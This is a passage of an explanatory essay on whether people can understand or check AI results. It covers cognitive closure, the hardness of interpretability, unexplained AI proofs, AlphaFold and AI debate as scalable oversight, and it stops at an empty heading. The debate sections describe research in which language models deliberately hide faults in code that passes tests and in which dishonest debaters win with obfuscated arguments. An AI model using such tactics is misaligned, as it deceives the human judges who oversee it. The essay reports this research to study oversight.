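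Krenn and colleagues surveyed dozens of scientists and found cases where people had learned reusable ideas from a computer's results. In one, a computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ instead of the densely packed NH₃ molecules researchers had expected. The researchers recognised this as a form of ionisation, familiar from acids and bases, and chemists now use the principle without running the simulation.

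In another case, a neural network learned to predict the motion of planets and moons from 30 years of observations. A second program then searched for a formula that matched the network's behaviour, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers had supplied several symmetries and other physical laws. Krenn and colleagues warn against relying on such rediscoveries, because people who already know the answer may build it into the method without noticing.

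Krenn and colleagues propose that an AI system has understood something if it can pass the understanding on to a human expert. To test this, a teacher explains a theory to a student, and a referee questions both. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher has understood the theory. Krenn and colleagues go further and say that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it, and that this should "always be possible", however far the idea is beyond current knowledge.

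The test doesn't establish the stronger claim that machines can always teach people what they understand. Teaching Mandarin requires knowing it, but many people who know Mandarin can't teach it. The cases in the survey can't establish the claim either, because people found and reported them only after someone had understood what the machine had to teach. The same applies to the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. Krenn and colleagues also say in a footnote that the student and the referee could be machines, so a machine could pass the test by teaching another machine, without any human understanding what was taught.

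They could reply that something nobody can explain shouldn't be called "understanding". Machines then could not have understanding that people are unable to share, but only because of how the word is defined. A machine might still make correct predictions using an idea that every human student failed to learn, which is what worries Schwartz.

Schwartz replies that people don't expect to teach calculus to a cat. He adds that the old advice about explaining your work to a child is misleading, since a child and a Nobel laureate have the same cognitive capacity on an evolutionary scale. But the comparison with a cat is doubtful, because people, unlike cats, can write down a definition and build another on top of it. Schwartz himself stresses how much good notation has helped physics, such as the diagrams Richard Feynman invented for particle interactions.

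### The bat and the lion

Schwartz also compares AI with two animals from twentieth-century philosophy. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Thomas Nagel argued that people can't know what it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down and squeaking, but this only shows what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat.

Nagel thought there might be facts humans could never comprehend because they lack the right kind of concepts, but his argument concerns experience. People understand how sonar works and can explain how a bat catches a moth. Nagel even says a Martian scientist without eyesight could understand lightning or a rainbow as a physical phenomenon, because such things can be understood from many points of view. On this account, a proof or a theory of particle decay is more like the rainbow than the bat's experience.

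In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein says that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Just before this, he describes a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions, who can't understand the people even after mastering their language. The usual interpretation is that understanding speech depends on sharing a way of life. If so, much of the difficulty may be practical, since a traveller can stay for years and learn the customs. Language models are also less foreign than a lion in one respect, because they learned from human writing. The lion is a better comparison for the agents Silver and Sutton want, which would learn mainly from their own experience.

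### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued more directly that human understanding is limited in principle. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that property or theory. Monkeys can form concepts that rats can't, and people can form concepts that monkeys can't. McGinn thinks it would be strange if this series ended with a mind that could understand everything.

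McGinn's example is the link between the brain and consciousness. He argues that people can observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses. Scientists can also infer things they don't observe, but he thinks inferences from observations of the brain will only produce more physical concepts. He concludes that people can't understand the property that links the brain to consciousness, even though it exists and is natural. Another type of mind might understand it easily.

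Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that monkeys can't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This weakens the comparison with monkeys, but it doesn't rule out closure. People may be able to ask some questions whose answers they can't understand, and there may be other questions they can't ask at all.

Evidence for McGinn's position is hard to find, because a concept nobody can learn looks the same as one nobody has found yet. The network that multiplied modulo 113 seemed to have no clear structure until Nguyen reordered the numbers. AI could make better evidence possible. If a concept reliably improved a machine's results, other machines learned it from examples, and able people still failed to learn it after years of good teaching, cognitive closure would become a plausible explanation. No such case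 is known, though the AlphaZero study would have filtered out most such cases.

### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, denies that there are ideas no human could understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks people are universal in the same way when it comes to explanations. In his view, people are limited only by memory and speed, which tools can extend, as pencil and paper already do. He regards the idea that other minds could understand something ours can't as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

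The argument is weakest in its step from computing to explaining. The universality of computers guarantees that a person could carry out the steps of a computation, but not that they would understand it. For example, a person with enough paper could calculate PaLM's next token by hand, with roughly one multiplication for each weight. At one multiplication a second, nonstop, this would take about 17,000 years. The person would have followed every step and still not know why the token was "Paris".

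Deutsch holds that people create explanations by guessing and criticising, and that this process can reach any explanation. This is a reasonable extrapolation from the history of science, in which people have repeatedly learned concepts that would have baffled their ancestors, but it hasn't been proved. An idea could also be closed to humans without being supernatural. On McGinn's view, such an idea would be an ordinary fact about nature that our brains happen to be unable to represent.

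Even if Deutsch is right, the limits he describes would matter if an explanation took longer than a lifetime to read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 60 years would get through about 2.6 billion words. If the shortest explanation of some result had 10 billion words, four people could read a quarter each, but none of them would have seen how the whole fits together.

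People might find new concepts that shorten the explanation, as programmers shortened the Lean code for the Riemann proof, but some explanations may have no short version. Longer lives or larger memories would also remove the limit, so by the usual definition it is a limit in practice. For people alive today, though, it would be as final as McGinn's closure. If understanding the result required an artificial memory thousands of times larger than a brain's, it would be debatable whether a human had understood it.

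### Most functions have no short description

Some things provably have no short description. A rule that takes ten bits (ten yes-or-no facts) and gives a yes or a no has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible inputs. It can answer each input either way, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different rules. Listing a rule's 1,024 answers is enough to specify it, and takes 1,024 bits.

Now count the shorter descriptions. There is one description with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on. The number with fewer than 1,000 bits is

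1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹⁹ = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1

Each description can pick out at most one rule, so fewer than one rule in 2²⁴ (about 17 million) has a description even slightly shorter than the full list of answers. This holds for any language fixed in advance. Someone could invent a one-word name for a complicated rule, but the word's definition would have to count as part of the description.

The counting argument limits all minds equally, and it doesn't show that nearly all of an AI system's rules are beyond human understanding. The count covers every possible rule, and most of them have no more pattern than a list of coin tosses. Such a rule has no reason behind it to understand, so even a superhuman machine could only store the list.

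A trained network that succeeds on new cases can't be using a typical rule from this count. A typical rule's answers are like coin tosses, so seeing 1,023 of them wouldn't help predict the last one. The network that learned addition modulo 113 was right on nearly all the sums it hadn't seen. If the answers had been random, it would have been right on less than 1% of them. Writing out the whole addition table takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule the network found fits in a sentence.

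But a real regularity can still take a very long time to describe. PaLM's weights, at 16 bits each, take up about a terabyte, which is far too much for anyone to read, though minute compared with a list of the right answers for every possible text. A network's success on new cases shows that it has compressed its task a great deal, but not necessarily enough for a person to understand. Researchers have to study each network to find out how far the compression can go.

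### How hard is it to find an explanation?

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too much computation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies three questions about a yes-or-no decision, such as a rejected application. What is the smallest change that would reverse it? What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? If some facts are fixed, how many of the possible cases would succeed?

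They compared neural networks with two kinds of model that people usually consider more readable. A decision diagram, a general form of decision tree, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A perceptron adds up weighted facts and compares the total with a threshold.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
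| Smallest set of facts that guarantees it | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Number of successful cases | Easy | Hard | Hard |

A question is "easy" if the time needed to answer it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. It is "hard" if it is at least as difficult as 3-SAT, which no method can solve that quickly unless P equals NP. The results largely match the common belief that neural networks are less interpretable. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability. A decision diagram can be hard to explain in this sense, which shows how far the definition can depart from what people find readable.

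*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies similar problems about the inside of a network. One is to find the smallest group of neurons that still gives the network's answer to a certain input when all the others are switched off. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible groups. The paper proves that this problem is computationally hard even for shallow networks, and that several standard kinds of approximation are intractable too. The problem is harder still if the group has to match the network on every possible input. This may explain why researchers sometimes find a circuit that works on their test examples but fails elsewhere.

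More modest questions are easy to answer. Investigators can quickly find the neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another. They can also find a group that gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. They can do this by switching off neurons one at a time until the answer changes, which takes at most 300 tests in the same network. The group may include many unnecessary neurons, but investigators can still learn something useful from it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues the search for automatic methods with provable guarantees.

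These theorems concern the worst case over all possible networks. Training might produce networks whose structure makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Hard problems can also be manageable in practice. Finding a small circuit for a single input can be translated into a logic puzzle like 3-SAT, and existing programs solve many large puzzles of that kind.

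OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) uses a method that is faster in theory but makes no difference to any real problem. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method only does exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. A problem can also be hard in theory while most of its real instances are easy. The refutation doesn't affect the main hardness results for explanations, because they need only the weaker assumption that P and NP differ.

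Hardness of this kind is also little evidence about the limits of human minds, since it limits any search for an explanation, whether by a human or a machine. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Similarly, a machine might need a huge amount of computation to find a small circuit that a person could then understand in an afternoon. Investigators also rarely need the smallest circuit. Researchers could use the Dallas graph to predict how Claude's answers would change, even though nobody had proved that the graph was minimal.

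## What is lost when a result is proved but not understood?

Mathematicians argued about this after Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem in 1976, and they are arguing about it again now that AI systems produce proofs in bulk. OpenAI released more than 700 research papers on one day in October 2026, according to the number theorist Calegari (2026) in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*.

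### The four colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. (Countries that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours.) Francis Guthrie suspected this in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England.

The proof is by contradiction. If some maps needed a fifth colour, there would be a smallest such map, and no country on it could have just three neighbours. A mapmaker could merge such a country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country in a colour that its three neighbours don't use. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument of this kind rules it out.

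Every map has at least one country with five neighbours or fewer. If all such countries were reducible, the theorem could be proved in a page or two. Alfred Kempe published a proof of this kind in 1879, and no one pointed out for eleven years that it failed for countries with five neighbours. Appel and Haken instead used 1,476 larger arrangements of countries. A computer showed that each arrangement is reducible, and a long argument using 487 rules showed that the smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of these arrangements.

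The idea behind Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem is easy to explain, but nobody could say why all 1,476 arrangements are reducible, only that the computer had checked each one. Few people read even the parts written for humans. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas (1998) quotes Appel and Haken's description of what a reader faces: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, 400 pages of microfiche, and about 1,200 hours of computer time. The most thorough attempt at verification that Thomas knew of was a master's thesis, whose author got through about 40% of one part of the proof in a year.

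Thomas and three colleagues also tried to check the proof. They soon gave up and built their own, using the same basic idea but only 633 arrangements and 32 rules. Their version still needs a computer, but other people have verified it independently and mathematicians have used its ideas to prove more general results. Thomas nevertheless wrote that the theorem "is not yet fully understood". Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that the latest proof has given mathematicians important new insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines that they use to represent maps.

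### Knowing a theorem by experiment

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that anyone who accepted Appel and Haken's proof had changed what "proof" means. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof, that is, check it by hand from beginning to end. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this one, and people believed it because they had found computers reliable, much as astronomers trust a telescope. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians now knew a theorem partly by experiment.

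Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius among them called Simon. Simon's early proofs were brilliant, and the others could check them. His later proofs were too long to check, but by then the others trusted him, and "Simon says" became an accepted way to justify a theorem. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

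Critics replied that long proofs by hand rest on the same kind of evidence. A mathematician who reaches page 40 relies on remembering page 3 correctly and on having made few mistakes in the past. If that counts as experiment, then much of traditional mathematics was already experimental. This seems right about certainty. The computer's part of the proof is also much less open to doubt than it was in 1979, because Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem in 2005, using a proof checker similar to Lean.

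But surveying a proof can also help a reader see why the theorem is true, and better computers don't restore that benefit. Secco and Pereira (2017) describe how the dispute came to draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments. Roughly, an experiment shows that a procedure had a certain result, whereas someone who follows a proof sees that the procedure had to have that result.

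### Thurston and the fields that emptied

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston (1994) wrote that the dispute reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" rather than a concern about certainty. He compared it to the experience of people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't want the list. In his view, mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, and theorems are one means of doing this.

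Thurston's account of understanding helps explain what a formal proof can lack. He lists different ways of thinking about a derivative in calculus, including as the slope of a tangent, a rate of change, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and what someone would see by looking at a curve under stronger and stronger microscopes. These start to look the same when translated into formal definitions, so a reader who has only the formal version misses most of what an expert knows.

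Thurston had also seen his own unexplained results do harm. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students not to enter it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He blamed his papers, which assumed background few readers had, and a system of credit that left little reward for anyone who came later, rather than a lack of interesting questions. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to write down how he actually thought, and sent his notes to about 1,200 people.

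That is one mathematician's recollection, but Calegari describes something similar in the classification of finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete. Interest in the field then cooled, even though one case took another two decades to finish and good questions remained, such as why the Monster group exists. In both fields, the proofs were written by humans who could answer questions about them, and other mathematicians still drifted away once the famous problems were solved.

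Thurston wrote his essay in reply to the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn, who worried about the opposite problem, people sharing exciting ideas that nobody has properly proved. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they objected that he had drawn attention away from the need for a reliable written record. Lean now meets that need very well, so most of the present argument is about Thurston's concern, human understanding.

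### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) denied that this was a solution. They think a genuine proof has to satisfy both a logical notion of proof, which a Lean file can satisfy completely, and an intelligible one, which requires ideas that mathematicians can grasp and pass on. They compared OpenAI's answer to "42", a computer's answer to the question of life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. They made a similar argument about the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

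One of their reasons is that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle a reader can check the argument alone. Another reason is that the ideas in a proof help people prove other things. De Toffoli and Duede add that before AI separated the two notions, they went together, because nobody could construct an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true.

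In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls that David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones. As far as Nesterov knows, no mathematician has ever submitted an article written strictly in that form. So when mathematicians said "proof", they usually meant something written for people.

Long human proofs are harder to fit into the definition. The proof of the classification is so long that hardly anyone can have read all of it. As far as Thomas knew, nobody had independently verified even all of the part of Appel and Haken's proof that was meant to be checked by hand. These proofs don't meet the definition if one person has to grasp the entire argument. They may meet it if a community can grasp the argument in pieces, but then so could the Riemann proof once specialists have divided it up. The phrase "in principle"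 doesn't separate them either, since a very patient reader could in principle go through every line of the Lean code.

The classification still differs from an AI proof, because somebody had understood each part of it when it was written and could answer questions about it. But this difference shrinks as people work through the AI proof. On De Toffoli and Duede's definition, the Riemann hypothesis could therefore go from unproved to proved without anyone changing a line of the code. It seems clearer to say that the theorem is proved and that much of the explanation is missing. Little of their argument depends on this choice of words, because they agree that a Lean proof provides certainty and is an important contribution.

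### Can people use a theorem they don't understand?

The mathematician Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, makes the stronger claim that "understanding and utility are inseparable". He argues that people who lack understanding can't tell what they need to know. When someone from another field asks a mathematician a question, answering a different question would usually help more, and the two have to work together to find it. An answer on its own is therefore often of little use.

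Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about adding whole numbers. Cohn hasn't studied the proof, but supposes for the sake of argument that it is valid. It has still had little impact, because other mathematicians have been unable to understand it fully. The example shows less than it seems to about the loss of understanding alone, because Mochizuki's readers had no certificate that the result was true. Without one, someone who can't follow the proof can't be sure of the theorem either.

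A certified theorem can be useful immediately. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a method for testing whether a number *n* is prime. It tries a series of smaller numbers, each of which may reveal that *n* has other factors. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, then whenever *n* isn't prime, at least one number up to

2 × (ln *n*)²

will reveal it, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number with 100 digits, this limit is about 106,000, which is no trouble for a computer. Before November 2026, a number that survived all these trials was certainly prime only if an unproved hypothesis was true. Now it is certainly prime, and nobody who runs the test needs to know why the hypothesis holds. The practical gain is small, because mathematicians have had a different method since 2002 that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. But the same thing happened at once to hundreds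 of other results that assumed it.

Cohn could answer that Miller understood very well how the hypothesis bore on his test. He did, but he understood a consequence of the hypothesis, which he had worked out decades before anyone had a proof of the hypothesis itself. People need to understand a good deal to use a theorem, but they don't necessarily need to understand its proof.

Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, takes a position between these. He agrees with most of what Thurston's followers say but points out that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof isn't illuminating. If an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested but would also feel that the work wasn't finished.

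A certificate can also help people find the explanation, because they no longer have to wonder whether the statement is true and they have a complete argument to take apart. Thomas and his colleagues were in a similar position when they set out to simplify the four colour proof, as were the researchers who found shorter refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days.

Somebody still has to do that work, which Cohn's title refers to as "technical debt." Programmers use this term for the extra work that hastily written code leaves for whoever maintains it later. Cohn finds that AI solutions are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation, so reading one can be exceptionally unpleasant even when it contains a new idea. Mathematicians also write messy first versions, but they try to clean them up.

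### Who gets the credit

The number of results that are proved but not understood will grow if nobody has a reason to explain them. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao explains why mathematicians reward the wrong thing. Someone who solved a hard problem used to develop new techniques, train students and deepen other people's understanding along the way, so solving problems was a reasonable measure of progress on all these goals. Journals, prizes and jobs came to depend on it. AI can now solve problems without advancing these goals. Tao cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

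Tao divides the work on a proof into five stages: finding it, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and fitting it into the textbooks in its best form. AI has greatly accelerated the first two, so he expects a backlog at the later ones. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. He also warns that AI could make a proof read too smoothly. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as a lemma written with unusual care, and these show readers where to slow down.

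His remedy is to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and rewriting. He suggests that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. By October he was putting this more strongly, calling further blind optimisation of problem-solving "actively harmful" in the slides for *Math 2.0* (2026).

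Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, argues from his own career that theorems were never the main product of mathematics. One of his best results was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions, which was the hard part. He never submitted the result to a journal. His reputation came instead from proving a well-known conjecture, and one of those definitions was key to the proof. He once announced a theorem at the bottom of a conference slide without writing out the proof, hoping that a younger mathematician would do it. He later realised that claiming the result had removed the incentive for anyone to write it up. A company that releases hundreds of unexplained results could have the same effect on a much larger scale.

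If Bessis is right, AI has so far taken over more of the most visible part of mathematics than of the most important part. That could change, since his argument doesn't rule out machines learning to find good definitions too. Thurston's aim would remain even then. Cohn stresses that nobody can understand something deeply by passively receiving it, however good the teacher, so people would still have to work through the machine's ideas themselves.

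There are several proposals for rewarding the work of explaining proved results. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, wants universities to treat a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have treated the proof of an open problem. Calegari wants departments to hire people who return to solved problems and find what the first proof missed. Explanations are harder to reward because only readers can judge them, whereas a computer can check a proof. Tao admits that good exposition is a much fuzzier target.

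### What the Clay Institute and STOC have done

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each Millennium Prize Problem, so it has to decide what counts as a solution. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but doesn't award the prize. The institute expects an arduous journey to "rigorous human understanding", which it says is required. It acknowledges that it wrote its rules when formal verification was much less developed, but says that their principles, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold. So a Lean certificate, however reliable, seems to meet only part of what the institute wants.

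STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors for evidence that they understand their own papers. Its committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem or the area. The committee worried about receiving too many papers, and about talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions. It limited each author to five submissions for the 2027 conference, but STOC still lists 1,665 papers, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years.

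Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes. The *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear in it and explain the main ideas, the difficulties and how the paper overcomes them. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers judge mainly the paper and don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

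This test is close to Tao's rule and is fairly weak. An author can rehearse a recording, perhaps from a script that an AI system wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. A nervous expert might come across worse than a confident beginner. But it would be hard to talk for 20 minutes about where the difficulties in a proof lie without some idea of how it works. The committee describes the new rules as experiments.

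### Accurate predictions without a theory

A similar problem arises in science outside mathematics when a system predicts correctly and nobody has a theory of why. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, is a well-documented case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the chain. In a blind competition in 2020, AlphaFold 2 placed proteins' backbone atoms with a typical error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

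AlphaFold 2 and similar programs became very good at predicting a protein's final shape. Biologists could use these predictions at once, as mathematicians can use a certified theorem, but they still didn't understand how a protein folds into that shape. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) compared the steps the programs take to reach a structure with experimental evidence about real proteins, to test whether the programs had learned how proteins fold. The programs matched this evidence less well than a trivial method based on features such as the length of the chain.

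A scientist without a theory can't be as sure of untested cases as a mathematician with a Lean certificate, though Schwartz, who is content to admire science that people can't grasp, might not mind. The certificate covers every case of the theorem, whereas a record of accurate predictions covers only cases like those already tested. Buel and Walters (2022) tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins with single mutations that experiments had shown to disrupt their structure, and it predicted shapes much like the normal ones. A good theory of folding would have helped biologists foresee the disruption, and a doctor may need to know whether a patient's mutation is disruptive.

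## Can people check AI reasoning that they cannot follow?

People can rely on a proof that the proof checker Lean has verified, even if none of them has followed it, but few subjects outside mathematics have a check as good. For other subjects, some AI researchers have proposed having two AI systems argue against each other, so that a person has to judge only the point on which the systems disagree.

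### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone wants to split 8,051 into two smaller factors. If they try the primes in order (2, 3, 5 and so on), the first one that works is the 23rd, 83, which goes into 8,051 exactly 97 times. Anyone given the answer can confirm it with a single multiplication. The gap between the work of finding the factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. If the two factors were primes with 50 digits each, a person could still multiply them on paper, but even a fast computer that tried the primes in order would need far longer than the age of the universe to find them.

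Other answers are harder to check. If AlphaZero recommends a Go move, a weaker player has no quick way to confirm that it is the best one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggest in *AI safety via debate* that people may still recognise a mistake in an answer once somebody points it out. If the supposed mistake is also hard to judge, somebody else can point out a flaw in the objection, and so on until the dispute reaches something a person can decide.

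### Better and worse checks

Formal proofs can be checked most reliably, followed by code with tests. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones, so it can miss a fault that appears only on other inputs. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models deliberately hide faults in programs that still had to pass their original tests.

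Experiments are slower and more expensive, and like AlphaFold's record, they cover only the conditions that somebody tried. People can check forecasts against events, but often too late to be useful, and one outcome is weak evidence. If one system gave a 90% chance of rain and another gave 70%, rain would favour the first system by only 9 to 7.

Answers to questions of policy and value are the hardest to check. A city that closes a street to cars can later measure changes in traffic and shop sales, but no measurement settles how much lost trade a quieter street is worth. A new way of checking would therefore help most with questions like these. But researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers, because they need the answers to score the judges.

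### When a check passes the wrong thing

A reliable check can still accept a wrong answer if the requirement it tests is wrong. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of names, but requires only that each name in the output come before the next one in the alphabet. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which allowed zero, has the same kind of fault.

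*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a related problem with science tests for AI. A question may be meant to test whether a model can derive a number by mathematical analysis, but the model instead finds it by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The steps and answer are correct, but they don't show that the model can do the derivation. Looking for wrong steps is therefore a poor way to detect such shortcuts. Only about 42% of the solutions that a step-checking program flagged contained a real shortcut.

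Someone who only wanted the number would be satisfied with bisection. Whether a check has passed the wrong thing depends on what people wanted to know, which they have to decide themselves.

### How a debate works

Irving and colleagues propose debates in which two AI models receive the same question and each states an answer. The models take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, and training reinforces the behaviour that wins. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, training should favour honest answers.

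"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two models debating where someone should go on holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither model expects to change the judge's mind with another statement.

The judge never hears about the beaches or the average temperatures. All the possible arguments and replies form a huge tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. This path can be good evidence about the whole tree if both models choose their best replies. Similarly, a beginner at Go can't evaluate a professional's move but can count the score after two equally strong players finish the game.

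Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised version of debate, in which both sides play perfectly and the judge's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such a judge can reach the right answer to any problem that a computer could solve with memory limited in the same way, however long the computer took. They call this an analogy, since no real model plays perfectly.

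In a first experiment, the judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

### Halving the disputed argument

Debate can greatly shorten an argument if each step halves the part in dispute. Irving and colleagues use the counting of primes as an example. Suppose Model A claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It has to split its count, and claims 15 below 50 and 11 above. Model B accepts the 15 and disputes the 11. They keep splitting the disputed count until they disagree about a single number, 91, which Model A counted as a prime. The judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13.

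Now suppose that Model A presents an argument with 17 million steps, the same as the number of lines in the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but in a subject where no program can check the steps. Model B rejects the conclusion. The judge asks Model A what it has established by the halfway point. If Model B disputes that claim, the judge keeps the first half. If Model B accepts it, the mistake must come later, so the judge keeps the second half. The judge then asks the same question about the midpoint of the remaining half.

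| Rounds completed | Steps still in dispute, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17,000,000 |
| 5 | 531,250 |
| 10 | 16,602 |
| 15 | 519 |
| 20 | 17 |
| 25 | 1 |

After 24 rounds, two steps could remain, because 2²⁴ is slightly less than 17 million. After 25 rounds, one step remains, and the judge decides the debate by checking it. An argument twice as long would need only one more round.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of debate in which Model A writes out every step and Model B points to one of them. If each step combines two earlier yes-or-no values, the judge needs to read only about 28 bits: 25 to identify the step, one for its value and two for the values it came from. They prove that, for any problem an efficient debate can settle, the amount the judge must read grows only slowly with the problem's size.

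The halving works only if the argument divides into steps, as a proof does. A conclusion that rests on a dozen weak pieces of evidence at once may not divide this way. The judge also has to understand each midpoint claim. By step 8.5 million, Model A may have established a book's worth of results using terms the judge has never seen.

Irving and colleagues think a judge can sometimes assess an argument without knowing its terms. Someone who has never heard of functors can still reason that if the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, then the free functor is unique. But they expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a model could insert a statement that only looks logical.

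Model B also has to be able to locate the mistake. If it picks the wrong half even once, the debate ends at a correct step and Model A wins with a false conclusion.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can exploit this last condition with what they call an obfuscated argument. Both sides know that the argument's conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is.

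They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A standard test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest model could argue that the number is prime because it has no prime factors below some value *X* and none between *X* and the number itself. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest model that can't factor the number doesn't know which. The dishonest model can also say that the honest model's proof contains a mistake somewhere, so the two sides sound much the same to a judge.

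A judge might see through this example by realising that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The tactic was harder to detect in debates between people about physics, such as how a melting iceberg behaves. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. The debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After many repetitions, some of the claims are false, and the debater can use them to support the wrong answer.

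Checking a random sample of steps is unlikely to reveal a single error in a very long argument. If one of 17 million steps is wrong, a judge who checks 1,000 at random has a 1 in 17,000 chance of finding it. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because an honest one may also need every step to be right.

Experts who can't use concepts that a layperson lacks need a much longer argument, and they may not be able to find a mistake in it themselves. An AI system that explains itself to people could have the same problem.

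### Later versions of debate

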